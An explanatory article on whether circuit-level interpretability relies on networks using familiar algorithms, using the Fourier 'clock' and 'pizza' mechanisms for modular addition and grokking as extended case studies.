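# Does mechanistic interpretability depend on models using algorithms humans already know?

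## What circuit analysis is, and what "depending on known algorithms" could mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation its weights and activations carry out. Engineers choose a network's architecture and how it learns, but they do not write the procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training produces that procedure by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, without producing a description of it. Researchers often compare their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program.

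*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces circuit analysis to the early 1990s and before, when researchers described small networks as simple machines that step through a fixed set of states. In 2014, researchers looked inside an image classifier and found that its early layers detected edges and its later ones more complex patterns. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues turned such observations into a research programme called "Circuits", which others soon extended to language models. Some of the best-known results since then describe procedures that look familiar. One small network, for instance, adds numbers using the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis. This raises the question of whether the method works in general, or only where a network happens to use something people already know.

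### Inside a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input.

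Two neurons are enough to compute the distance between two numbers, a and b. The first has weights 1 and −1 and outputs ReLU(a − b), the second has weights −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(b − a), and the sum of their outputs is the distance. For a = 7 and b = 4, the outputs are 3 and 0, and the sum is 3. Without the ReLU, the outputs would be 3 and −3, and the sum would be zero for every input.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that combines neurons of this kind with a second sort of part. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one: a long list of numbers that stands for that token. The embedding starts a running total at its position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer then adds to that total in two ways. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes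 how well one position matches the others it may draw on, turns the matches into shares that sum to one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, with a large bank of neurons. After the last layer the model converts the total into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest logit is the likeliest continuation. Leaving aside some rescaling along the way,

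final total = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLP layers added.

Because the total is a sum, an analyst can ask what each part contributed. Single neurons are often poor units for this because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Analysts therefore often work with features, which are patterns across many neurons that track one concept and change the model's behaviour when strengthened or weakened. A feature is usually a direction in the space of activations.

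### How a circuit analysis proceeds

A circuit is a part of a network, including its connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. The first step requires choosing what counts as a part. An analysis that takes attention heads as its smallest parts, for example, will miss whatever the MLP layers do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that any network has one correct division into parts, independent of what the analyst wants to explain.

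Suppose an analyst received the distance network above without its description. The analyst would notice that the two neurons have mirror-image weights and are never active together. This suggests that one neuron measures how much a exceeds b, and the other measures how much b exceeds a.

One test is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what it can no longer do. With the first neuron held at zero, the network should fail whenever a is the larger number and work otherwise, and it does. A causal intervention is a stricter test. It changes an internal value to check whether the result is the specific one the explanation predicts. For example, if the inputs are 7 and 4, the first neuron's activation of 3 can be replaced with 8, its value for the inputs 9 and 1. If the hypothesis is right, the output must then be 8.

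The same tests apply to language models, with complications. Setting a part to zero can do damage simply because later parts depend on its usual value, so analysts often substitute its average over many inputs. A common causal intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) illustrates it with a circuit that completes a repeated word as it was completed earlier in the text. On "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", this circuit promotes the ending "ley". If analysts copy its output into a run on "Thus, the argument must be val", which the model would normally continue with "id", the prediction should switch to "ley".

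Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when activations from another input replace everything outside the circuit. Small circuits that pass both tests are rare, and the survey estimates that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. Even when ablating a part degrades the behaviour, the analyst may have described that part incorrectly, because it can matter for reasons the analyst has not considered. Davies and Khakzar note that ablating randomly chosen circuits sometimes has a similar effect. The tests are meant to secure a faithful explanation, which matches the network's internal computation as well as its answers.

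### Task, algorithm and implementation

Suppose the task is to decide whether ten cards, each bearing a number from 1 to 10, form a complete set. One algorithm is to sort the cards and check that they run from 1 to 10. Another is to tick off each card's number on a list and answer no as soon as a number repeats. If none repeats, the set is complete, because there are ten cards and only ten possible numbers. An implementation is whatever carries out the algorithm, such as hands moving cards on a table, a program on a laptop, or the weights of a network.

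The distinction goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who called the task level the "computational level". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses grammar to show how claims about a model can be sorted by level. The claim that a model completes sentences correctly is about the task. The claim that it first locates the subject and then matches the verb to it is about the algorithm, and the claim that certain neurons encode singular and plural is about the implementation.

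Sun and Toneva (2026) ran the card problem on transformers in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort and two that count, built each into a network by hand, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks got at least 96 percent of answers right, so their answers would hardly distinguish them, but their activations did. On a measure of whether two groups of networks have interchangeable internal representations, different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting procedures scored 0.01.

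A model's behaviour, mostly its errors, can still rule out algorithms. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent of the time when it was 29. A procedure that reliably counted one letter at a time would not be affected by which number is more common in ordinary text. But these results don't show what the model did instead.

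### Four degrees of familiarity

"Depending on known algorithms" can mean several things, because procedures vary in how familiar they are. The most familiar kind is a known algorithm, a method for the task that people had written down before anyone analysed the network. Sorting the cards and ticking them off are both examples.

A network might instead use known mathematics in a way nobody had foreseen. For example, it could assign a different prime to each number from 1 to 10, multiply the primes for the ten cards, and compare the product with that of a complete set. Because a whole number splits into primes in only one way, the products match if and only if the set is complete. The theorem is standard in number theory, but if nobody had thought of using it on cards, an analyst who knew it could still fail to consider this method.

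An unfamiliar mechanism is further from known algorithms. Its central idea appears nowhere in the literature, but people can follow it once somebody describes it. Once that description is published, the mechanism is a known algorithm for later analysts, and it becomes easy to forget that the first analyst had to work without it.

The far end is a procedure that nobody can describe briefly in human concepts. The description has to be brief because a complete list of weights describes any network exactly but gives no understanding of it. A network might judge the cards by adding up thousands of small overlapping tests that have no meaning individually but give the right answer in total. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines form concepts people have no words for. They cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016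 and write that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it. The move may be an example of such a procedure, but there might also be a short description that nobody has found yet.

### Finding, stating and checking

Prior knowledge could matter at three points in an analysis, and the same analysis may need much of it at one point and little at another.

Knowing the algorithm in advance could matter for finding the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, distinguish two routes. In "where-then-what", an analyst isolates the part of the network that drives the behaviour and then works out what it computes. In "what-then-where", the analyst writes down a candidate algorithm and searches the activations for it. Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose the candidate, and Sun and Toneva call the practice "highly ad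 hoc". Davies and Khakzar went further in 2024, writing that, to their knowledge, every circuit found in a real large language model had required a full description of the algorithm beforehand. Newer tools loosen that requirement. Barez and colleagues describe one that replaces a model's MLP layers with a more legible approximation and then traces, for a single prompt, which features influenced which. It needs no candidate algorithm, but someone still has to interpret the large graph of features it produces.

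An analyst needs vocabulary to state the mechanism. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the whole field as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms", so by their definition the work is unfinished if an analyst has located a computation but can't translate it. Sun and Toneva's method, for example, can indicate that two networks share an algorithm without describing the algorithm. A familiar word can also mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new word, as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has examined.

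Checking carries a different risk, because a familiar algorithm can pass the test even when the network does something else. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on exclusive-or, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. They tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each at several places in the network. Such a test needs a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect score from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing only simple rules, such as linear ones, avoids this result but requires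 assuming that networks store information in that simple form. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when the analyst has also tested rival algorithms, which requires knowing some.

### The suspicion and the opposing view

The successes of circuit analysis may show mainly that researchers picked cases they could recognise. Researchers like to work on tasks that a short program can solve, because they can list plausible algorithms before examining the network. When nobody can make such a list, the analysis stalls, and the failure may go unpublished. The published algorithms would then look familiar because of a selection effect in which tasks and findings people chose, not because of how networks work. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's unresolved problems, and Hewitt and colleagues add that researchers want to see human-like concepts in networks and are biased towards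 finding them. Sun and Toneva put the worry most strongly, saying that interpreting a model that solves a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for the task by hand. If so, the method is least useful for tasks that nobody knows how to program, which are the ones people built neural networks for. Even *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field, urges work on problems that matter and not only on toy problems that show off the methods.

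The opposing view is that researchers have learned procedures from networks that they did not expect. Analysts can recognise a procedure afterwards without having had it in mind beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues point to modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face), where people understood the network's strategy only in retrospect. Davies and Khakzar, who have doubts about large models, acknowledge studies of small ones in which analysts worked upwards from the parts without specifying an algorithm first. Hewitt and colleagues, who stress the gap between human and machine concepts, report that researchers extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players and then taught them to four top grandmasters. Defenders of small tasks add that other sciences also began with toy problems, and that a mechanism worked out in a small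 network gives analysts something to look for in a large one that they would not otherwise have considered.

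## The Fourier account of modular addition

In 2022, Neel Nanda reverse-engineered a small transformer that does modular addition using sines and cosines. Nanda wanted to explain grokking, an odd pattern in how some networks learn, and chose modular addition because other researchers had seen grokking there.

### Grokking

In January 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that a small network could master arithmetic long after it seemed to have finished learning. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they found this by accident. They were training a transformer to add modulo 97, using some of the possible sums for training and the rest for testing. The network memorised the sums it saw and failed on the others, and engineers normally stop training then. But one team member went on holiday and forgot to end the run, and automatic tests later showed the network answering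 unseen sums correctly. The team named this delayed jump grokking. When they projected the network's representations of the 97 numbers onto a plane, the numbers formed a circle, but their paper didn't explain what the network did with it.

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) gave a first answer in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller one in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main network reads three tokens (a number a, a number b and an equals sign) and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

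The network trained on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps improving the answers. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

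### Adding numbers by adding angles

On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1. Eleven o'clock is 330 degrees clockwise from the top and two o'clock is 60 degrees. Together they make 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, or one o'clock. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so adding angles gives the remainder without any division.

A clock with 113 positions works the same way, with the number a at the angle 2πa/113 (in radians, where a full turn is 2π). Consecutive numbers can also be placed k positions apart, where the whole number k is called the frequency. This puts a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Because 113 is prime, every number still gets its own position.

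A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two school identities then give the coordinates of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Nanda and colleagues found that the network follows this route. First, the embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at a few frequencies. An embedding is a lookup table, so it can store 113 values of a cosine as easily as any other 113 numbers.

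Next, the network needs the products on the right-hand side of the identities. This is the hard part, since most of what a network does is weighted addition. Two of the attention heads help, because a head multiplies the information it moves by the share of attention it gives, and here both vary as waves. The neurons also multiply, in a rougher way. For two angles x and y,

ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.70 cos x + 0.70 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y,

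and the last term is a product of the kind the identities require.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c. Another identity gives

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can hold, so this step is weighted addition again. In terms of the clock, it turns the hand back by c. If c is the right answer, the hand returns to the top, where the cosine has its maximum of 1. The network does this at each of its frequencies and adds the results, so that

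logit for c ≈ the sum over frequencies of α cos(w(a + b − c)),

where α is a constant that sets how much each frequency counts.

### Why several frequencies beat one

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. If a = 50 and b = 70, the sum is 120, so the answer modulo 113 is 7. At frequency 14, the answer 7 scores exactly 1. The answer 15 is wrong by 8, but 14 × 8 = 112, which is one position short of a full turn, so 15 scores 0.998. Networks turn logits into probabilities, and a lead of 0.002 would leave the two answers almost equally likely unless the weights were enormous.

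The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores of the right answer and two wrong ones, with all frequencies weighted equally.

| Frequency | Answer 7 (correct) | Answer 15 | Answer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

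Frequency 35 rules out answer 15 but barely lowers the score of answer 23, which falls behind mostly at frequency 52. No wrong answer scores well at all five frequencies. The highest total for a wrong answer is 2.59, for answer 23, so the correct answer's lead has grown from 0.002 to 2.41.

### The evidence

The main tool in the analysis was the discrete Fourier transform. Any list of 113 numbers equals a constant plus cosine and sine waves at frequencies 1 to 56, and the transform calculates how much of each wave the list contains. This only describes the same list in a different way. A list without regularities contains a little of every wave, so a list made of only a few waves is a sign of structure.

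When Nanda and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies were appreciably large. Five of these also mattered later in the network, and they called these five the key frequencies. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at the key frequencies, with a residual of less than 0.55 percent. The quantities those weights extract from the neurons were close to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which accounted for 93 to 98 percent of their variation. The formula for the logits accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the actual logits, well above the usual range for a circuit.

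The authors then intervened on the network and measured the damage by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over pairs. The loss is 0 if the network gives every right answer a probability of 1, and 4.7 if it guesses evenly among the 113 answers. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

- Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple combination of waves at one frequency. Replacing their activations with that combination raised the loss by 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged.
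- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent.
- Removing from the neurons' activations the ten directions that carry the key waves raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

The third result is the strongest evidence, because ablations usually damage a network somewhat even when the analyst has found the right circuit, but here the network did better without the parts that the explanation left out. Still, these tests show what the network represents at each stage better than they show how it gets from one stage to the next. Replacing a neuron's activation with a fitted wave confirms what the neuron outputs, but not how the ReLU produces it. Later work on a rival mechanism, the pizza algorithm, exploited this gap.

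The account also fit other networks. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. In further tests that varied the modulus, the amount of training data and the number of layers, some version of the algorithm appeared in every network that was trained with weight decay and learned to handle unseen pairs. The fit was sometimes looser. In one network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, the formula accounted for only 64 percent of the variation in the logits.

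### What happened during training

The account also explained grokking. Nanda and colleagues applied two measures to copies of the network from different points in training. Restricted loss is computed with only the key frequencies kept in the logits, which shows how well the Fourier mechanism would do alone. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing the key ones should raise the loss only if the network already relies on the Fourier mechanism.

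For the first 1,400 epochs, removing the key frequencies made little difference, as expected if the network was only memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them harmed performance more and more, and restricted loss began to fall. The network still performed poorly on unseen pairs throughout this period, so the mechanism was forming well before that performance improved. From then until about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been obscuring the correct ones, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply.

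This is good evidence for the account, because Nanda and his colleagues worked it out from the finished network and it then made sense of thousands of earlier epochs. Nanda acknowledged on the podcast AXRP that nobody could have built the measures without first understanding the final circuit. The measures also have no threshold, so researchers can't use them to predict when the jump will happen.

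Other things stayed unexplained. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly use, and 79 neurons fit no single frequency well. Nanda and Lieberum didn't know why training settled on these frequencies, or why it settled on five or six. They also hadn't worked out how the network memorises, and they couldn't explain a further small change after epoch 43,000.

### What Nanda knew beforehand

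The trigonometric identities are centuries old, and the Fourier transform is a standard tool. OpenAI's researchers had already seen the circle. But Nanda had not considered the algorithm beforehand, and writes that he found it only by reverse-engineering the weights.

Lieberum, who did much of the early work, noticed that the network's weights and activations were strongly periodic. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so an analyst can plot how an attention head or neuron responds to all of them at once, and these plots showed repeating patterns. The Fourier transform is the usual way to describe such patterns, and when Nanda applied it, he found that the embedding could be described with a few waves. Even then, he said on AXRP, he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood them, and needed another week or two to refine the account. He called the algorithm "emphatically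 not obvious in foresight", although it now seems to him the obvious way for a neural network to do the task. A researcher at DeepMind had come up with it independently, which Nanda took as a sign that finding it didn't take a freak inspiration.

The analysis depended on known mathematics, though it did not start from the list of known methods that sceptics of circuit analysis would expect. The periodic plots were useful because a standard tool for periodic patterns already existed. If the network had used a regularity for which mathematicians had no such tool, the same plots might have looked like noise, or like a pattern that researchers could not analyse further.

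Nanda has since reviewed the work in a comment on the original Nanda and Lieberum post. He is proud of it, mainly because it proved that people can extract "non-trivial and unexpected algorithms" from a trained network. He also thinks people overrate it. He says the techniques are specific to modular addition and Fourier analysis and of little use on real models, though he hopes the algorithm will turn out to matter for how language models add. He adds that grokking is fragile, since slightly more or less data makes it disappear, and that people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. He writes that heGchose, half by accident, a small model and a clean task that made the method unusually easy to apply. This supports the suspicion that the choice of tasks makes the method look better than it is, even though the algorithm surprised him.

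### Why training produces waves

Researchers then tried to explain where the waves come from. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task without any training. The network is simpler than Nanda's, with two layers and no attention, and its neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring makes multiplication easy, because (x + y)² contains the term 2xy.

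Each neuron in this solution has one frequency and two random shifts, φ and ψ, and it computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))².

This expands to a sum that includes cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ). The neuron's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). Multiplying the two gives half of cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the shifts have cancelled, plus a term in which they have not. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) shows that all the remaining terms also keep their random shifts, so they average out to nothing over many neurons, leaving only the cos(w(a + b − c)) term. If the neurons cover all 56 frequencies equally, these cosines add up to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong answer, a far larger lead than five frequencies can give.

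Trained networks resemble this hand-written solution. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports that a two-layer network trained to add four numbers modulo 11 ended up with the same kind of periodic weights. But the hand-written solution shows only that periodic weights can perform modular addition, not why training arrives at them instead of other weights that work equally well.

Morwani and colleagues addressed this in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). The margin is the gap between the scores of the right answer and its closest rival, on the input where that gap is smallest. Larger weights would widen the gap trivially, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size. Its theorem, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates, applies to two-layer networks with at least 4(P − 1) squaring neurons, where P is the modulus.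 In any such network with the largest possible margin, the weights of each neuron are cosines of a single frequency, the shift on its output equals the sum of the shifts on its two inputs, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. Gromov's solution has the same form, but here the form follows from maximizing the margin.

The theorem fits some networks better than others. Nanda and Lieberum had also trained a two-layer network without attention and found neurons at every frequency, as the theorem would later require, but their transformer used five of 56 frequencies. The theorem also describes the best possible network, not how training might reach it, and it uses a different measure of weight size from ordinary weight decay.

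In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how neurons acquire their frequencies during training. They trained two-layer networks of 512 neurons to add modulo 23 and found that each neuron ended up with one frequency, and that all 11 possible frequencies appeared among the neurons. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. They proved that, for squaring neurons with small starting weights, these components grow at different rates. The fastest-growing component is the one that starts out large and whose input and output shifts already nearly match. Its lead widens exponentially until it dominates the neuron. Nanda had earlier described a hint of this on AXRP, where he discussed a direction in the embedding that carried one wave after training and had already leaned towards that wave in the random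 starting weights.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, asked why the numbers settle on a circle. A well-supported theory of classifiers predicts that a network with 97 possible answers will spread them evenly in 96 dimensions, as far apart as possible, but in modular addition they found the answers on a two-dimensional circle. They calculate that spreading the answers out improves the loss by no more than a fixed amount, while the circle saves on weights in proportion to the number of answers, so training favors the circle when weight decay is strong enough. They also explain why the output weights form a circle before the embedding does.

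These theories differ on how many frequencies a network should use. Tan and colleagues' circle corresponds to one frequency, while the margin theorem requires all of them. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered used five. Each theory makes its own simplifying assumptions, and none applies to that transformer.

### Could theory have come first?

If theorists could derive a network's mechanism from its task and training, nobody would need to recognise it in the weights. The margin theorem comes closest to such a derivation. Its premises concern only the task, the shape of the network and the quantity to maximise, so someone could have proved it before examining a trained network. But Nanda and Lieberum had described the waves a year earlier, and the later theories rely on such observations. He et al. start by applying a Fourier transform to trained weights, and Tan et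 al. take the two-dimensional layout as an observed fact.

Even a theorist working from scratch would hardly have thought of the theorem without Fourier analysis, because its conclusion is about cosines. Fourier analysis is a natural idea for modular addition, since the numbers form a cycle and Fourier waves are the standard mathematics of cycles. But a theorist who started there would be recognising structure in the task instead of in the network. This approach can work where mathematicians already understand the task well, and researchers later extended the algorithm from modular addition to other groups. It is much less useful for a task such as writing English, whose structure nobody has described so completely.

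Theory can still predict details once someone has found the general form. For example, a result from He and colleagues links a neuron's starting weights to the frequency it will end up with, but asking which frequency that will be makes sense only to someone who knows that neurons settle on frequencies. The known form also doesn't extend very far by itself. Gromov could adapt the explicit solution to some other functions in modular arithmetic, but had no analytic solution for several more.

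## Two proposed mechanisms for the same sum: the clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues showed that their network starts with numbers on circles and ends with scores that follow the clock formula, but they tested the steps in between less thoroughly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found another procedure that starts from the same circles and ends with similar scores. They named it the pizza algorithm and called the angle-adding procedure the clock algorithm. Later papers revised both accounts, and one argues that trained networks do not use the clock at all.

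### A network that cannot multiply with attention

The clock needs products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). Attention heads can help supply them if the share of attention each head gives to each number varies with the input. Zhong and colleagues ruled this out in one network by making every head always draw equally on both numbers. For comparison, they trained a second network with ordinary attention. Both networks had one layer, learned to add modulo 59 from 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs, placed the numbers on circles, and reached full accuracy.

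Two observations showed that the constant-attention network was not using the clock. The first concerned gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when the point for one of the inputs moves slightly. In a product such as 3 × 5, a small increase in the 3 changes the result by five times that increase, while a small increase in the 5 changes it by only three times. In a function of the sum 3 + 5, both increases have the same effect. Since the clock multiplies, its gradients for a and b should usually differ. Zhong and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients on a scale where 100 percent means identical. The ordinary-attention network scored 33 percent and the constant-attention network 99 percent. This is evidence against the clock, but it reveals little about what the network does instead, because a network with constant attention adds the two embeddings before they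 reach its neurons, which almost guarantees equal gradients.

The other, more informative observation was that the correct answer's score in the constant-attention network varied with a − b. Pairs with the same difference had roughly the same score. Under the clock formula, the correct answer's score would be the same for every pair, because a + b − c is zero when c is the correct answer.

### Averaging two points

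The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle and uses its direction to find the sum. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3 o'clock, and the midpoint of 11 and 7 lies towards 9 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

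The network has to double the midpoint's angle to get the answer. Three o'clock is 90 degrees from the top, and twice that is 180 degrees, or 6 o'clock. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees, and twice that is 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, so the answer is again 6.

Doubling an angle t takes only absolute values:

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|.

Neurons can compute these absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the clock, cos t is the height above the centre and sin t is the distance to the right. The midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 11 and 7 both have height 0. The first lies 0.87 to the right, so its new height is 0 − 0.87 = −0.87. The second lies 0.5 to the left, so its new height is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the new horizontal position, which is 0 for both. The absolute values remove the difference between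 left and right, so both new points lie in the same direction, straight below the centre towards 6 o'clock.

The last step is the same as in the clock. The network compares the new point with the position of each candidate answer c, which gives these logits for one frequency:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not change which one scores highest, but it shrinks that answer's lead when a and b are far apart on the circle. If a and b are exactly opposite, the lead disappears. For example, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ.

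| Pair | Answer | Clock: score of the answer | Clock: lead over nearest rival | Pizza: score of the answer | Pizza: lead over nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 11 + 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite in the trained networks, but the correct answer still has only a very small lead for nearly opposite pairs. Zhong and colleagues proved that this weakness does not depend on the circuit, because any symmetric weighted sum of the two points' coordinates contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). They therefore define the pizza by its logit pattern rather than by a particular circuit.

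He and colleagues found that the weakness persists even when a network uses every frequency. For networks with squaring neurons, they proved that the logits have false peaks at 2a and 2b, about half as high as the peak at the right answer.

### Testing one circle at a time

A trained network uses several circles, and each can compensate for pairs that the others handle poorly. To see what a single circle does, Zhong and colleagues removed everything else from the embedding and left the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right. In the ordinary-attention network, accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b, and accuracy with three circles was 100 percent.

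"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares both formulas with the constant-attention network's logits. On each of the three isolated circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation and the clock formula for about 75 percent. An analyst who knew only the clock formula would have had no better fit to compare the 75 percent with.

The constant-attention network also had a partial remedy for opposite pairs. Each of the three circles had a partner on which the steps between numbers were twice as large. On a 12-hour clock with doubled steps, 1 is at 60 degrees and 7 is at 420 degrees, which is the same place. Their midpoint is at the 2 o'clock position, directly opposite the answer, 8. If this circle gives the highest score to whatever lies opposite the midpoint, it solves the pairs that the first circle cannot. Zhong and colleagues found that the finished network still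 got 99.7 percent of pairs right without these partner circles. They suspect that the partners help early in training and that weight decay then makes them less important.

The clock formula did not fit perfectly either. On isolated circles in the ordinary-attention network, the correct answer's score varied with a + b, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise final step.

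### From constant to ordinary attention

Zhong and colleagues turned their two observations into metrics to classify many networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity between the gradients for a and b. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of how much it varies over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs almost determines the score, which indicates the pizza mechanism. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary-attention network, and Zhong and colleagues place the usual boundary at about 0.4.

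They then trained networks that mix the two kinds of attention, with an attention rate that runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Among networks with circular embeddings, low rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width strengthening the other layers more than attention, because a head's share is a single number at any width.

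The division was not strict. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports a very wide network with ordinary attention, found after several attempts, that both metrics classified as a pizza. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. In one ordinary-attention network, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. The task was the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted from it alone which pattern a network would end up with.

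### Networks without circles

All these comparisons leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. They counted an embedding as circular if the four directions in which it varied most each matched a single wave almost perfectly. Only 34.31 percent of one-layer networks passed this test, along with 9.95 percent of those with two layers, 11.55 percent with three and 6.08 percent with four. All the networks tested had reached 100 percent accuracy on the pairs held back from training. The embeddings that failed formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

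Tan and colleagues nevertheless call the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and cite Zhong and colleagues in support. The percentages do not refute this outright, because they come from a deliberate sweep over widths and attention rates, and the test for circularity is strict. Some of the curves also resembled Lissajous figures, which appear when the axes of a plot show waves of different frequencies, so those networks may have used the same waves in another arrangement. Still, researchers worked out the clock and the pizza on the networks that were easiest to read, the kind of selection effect that sceptics of circuit analysis suspect.

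### Inside the pizza network's neurons

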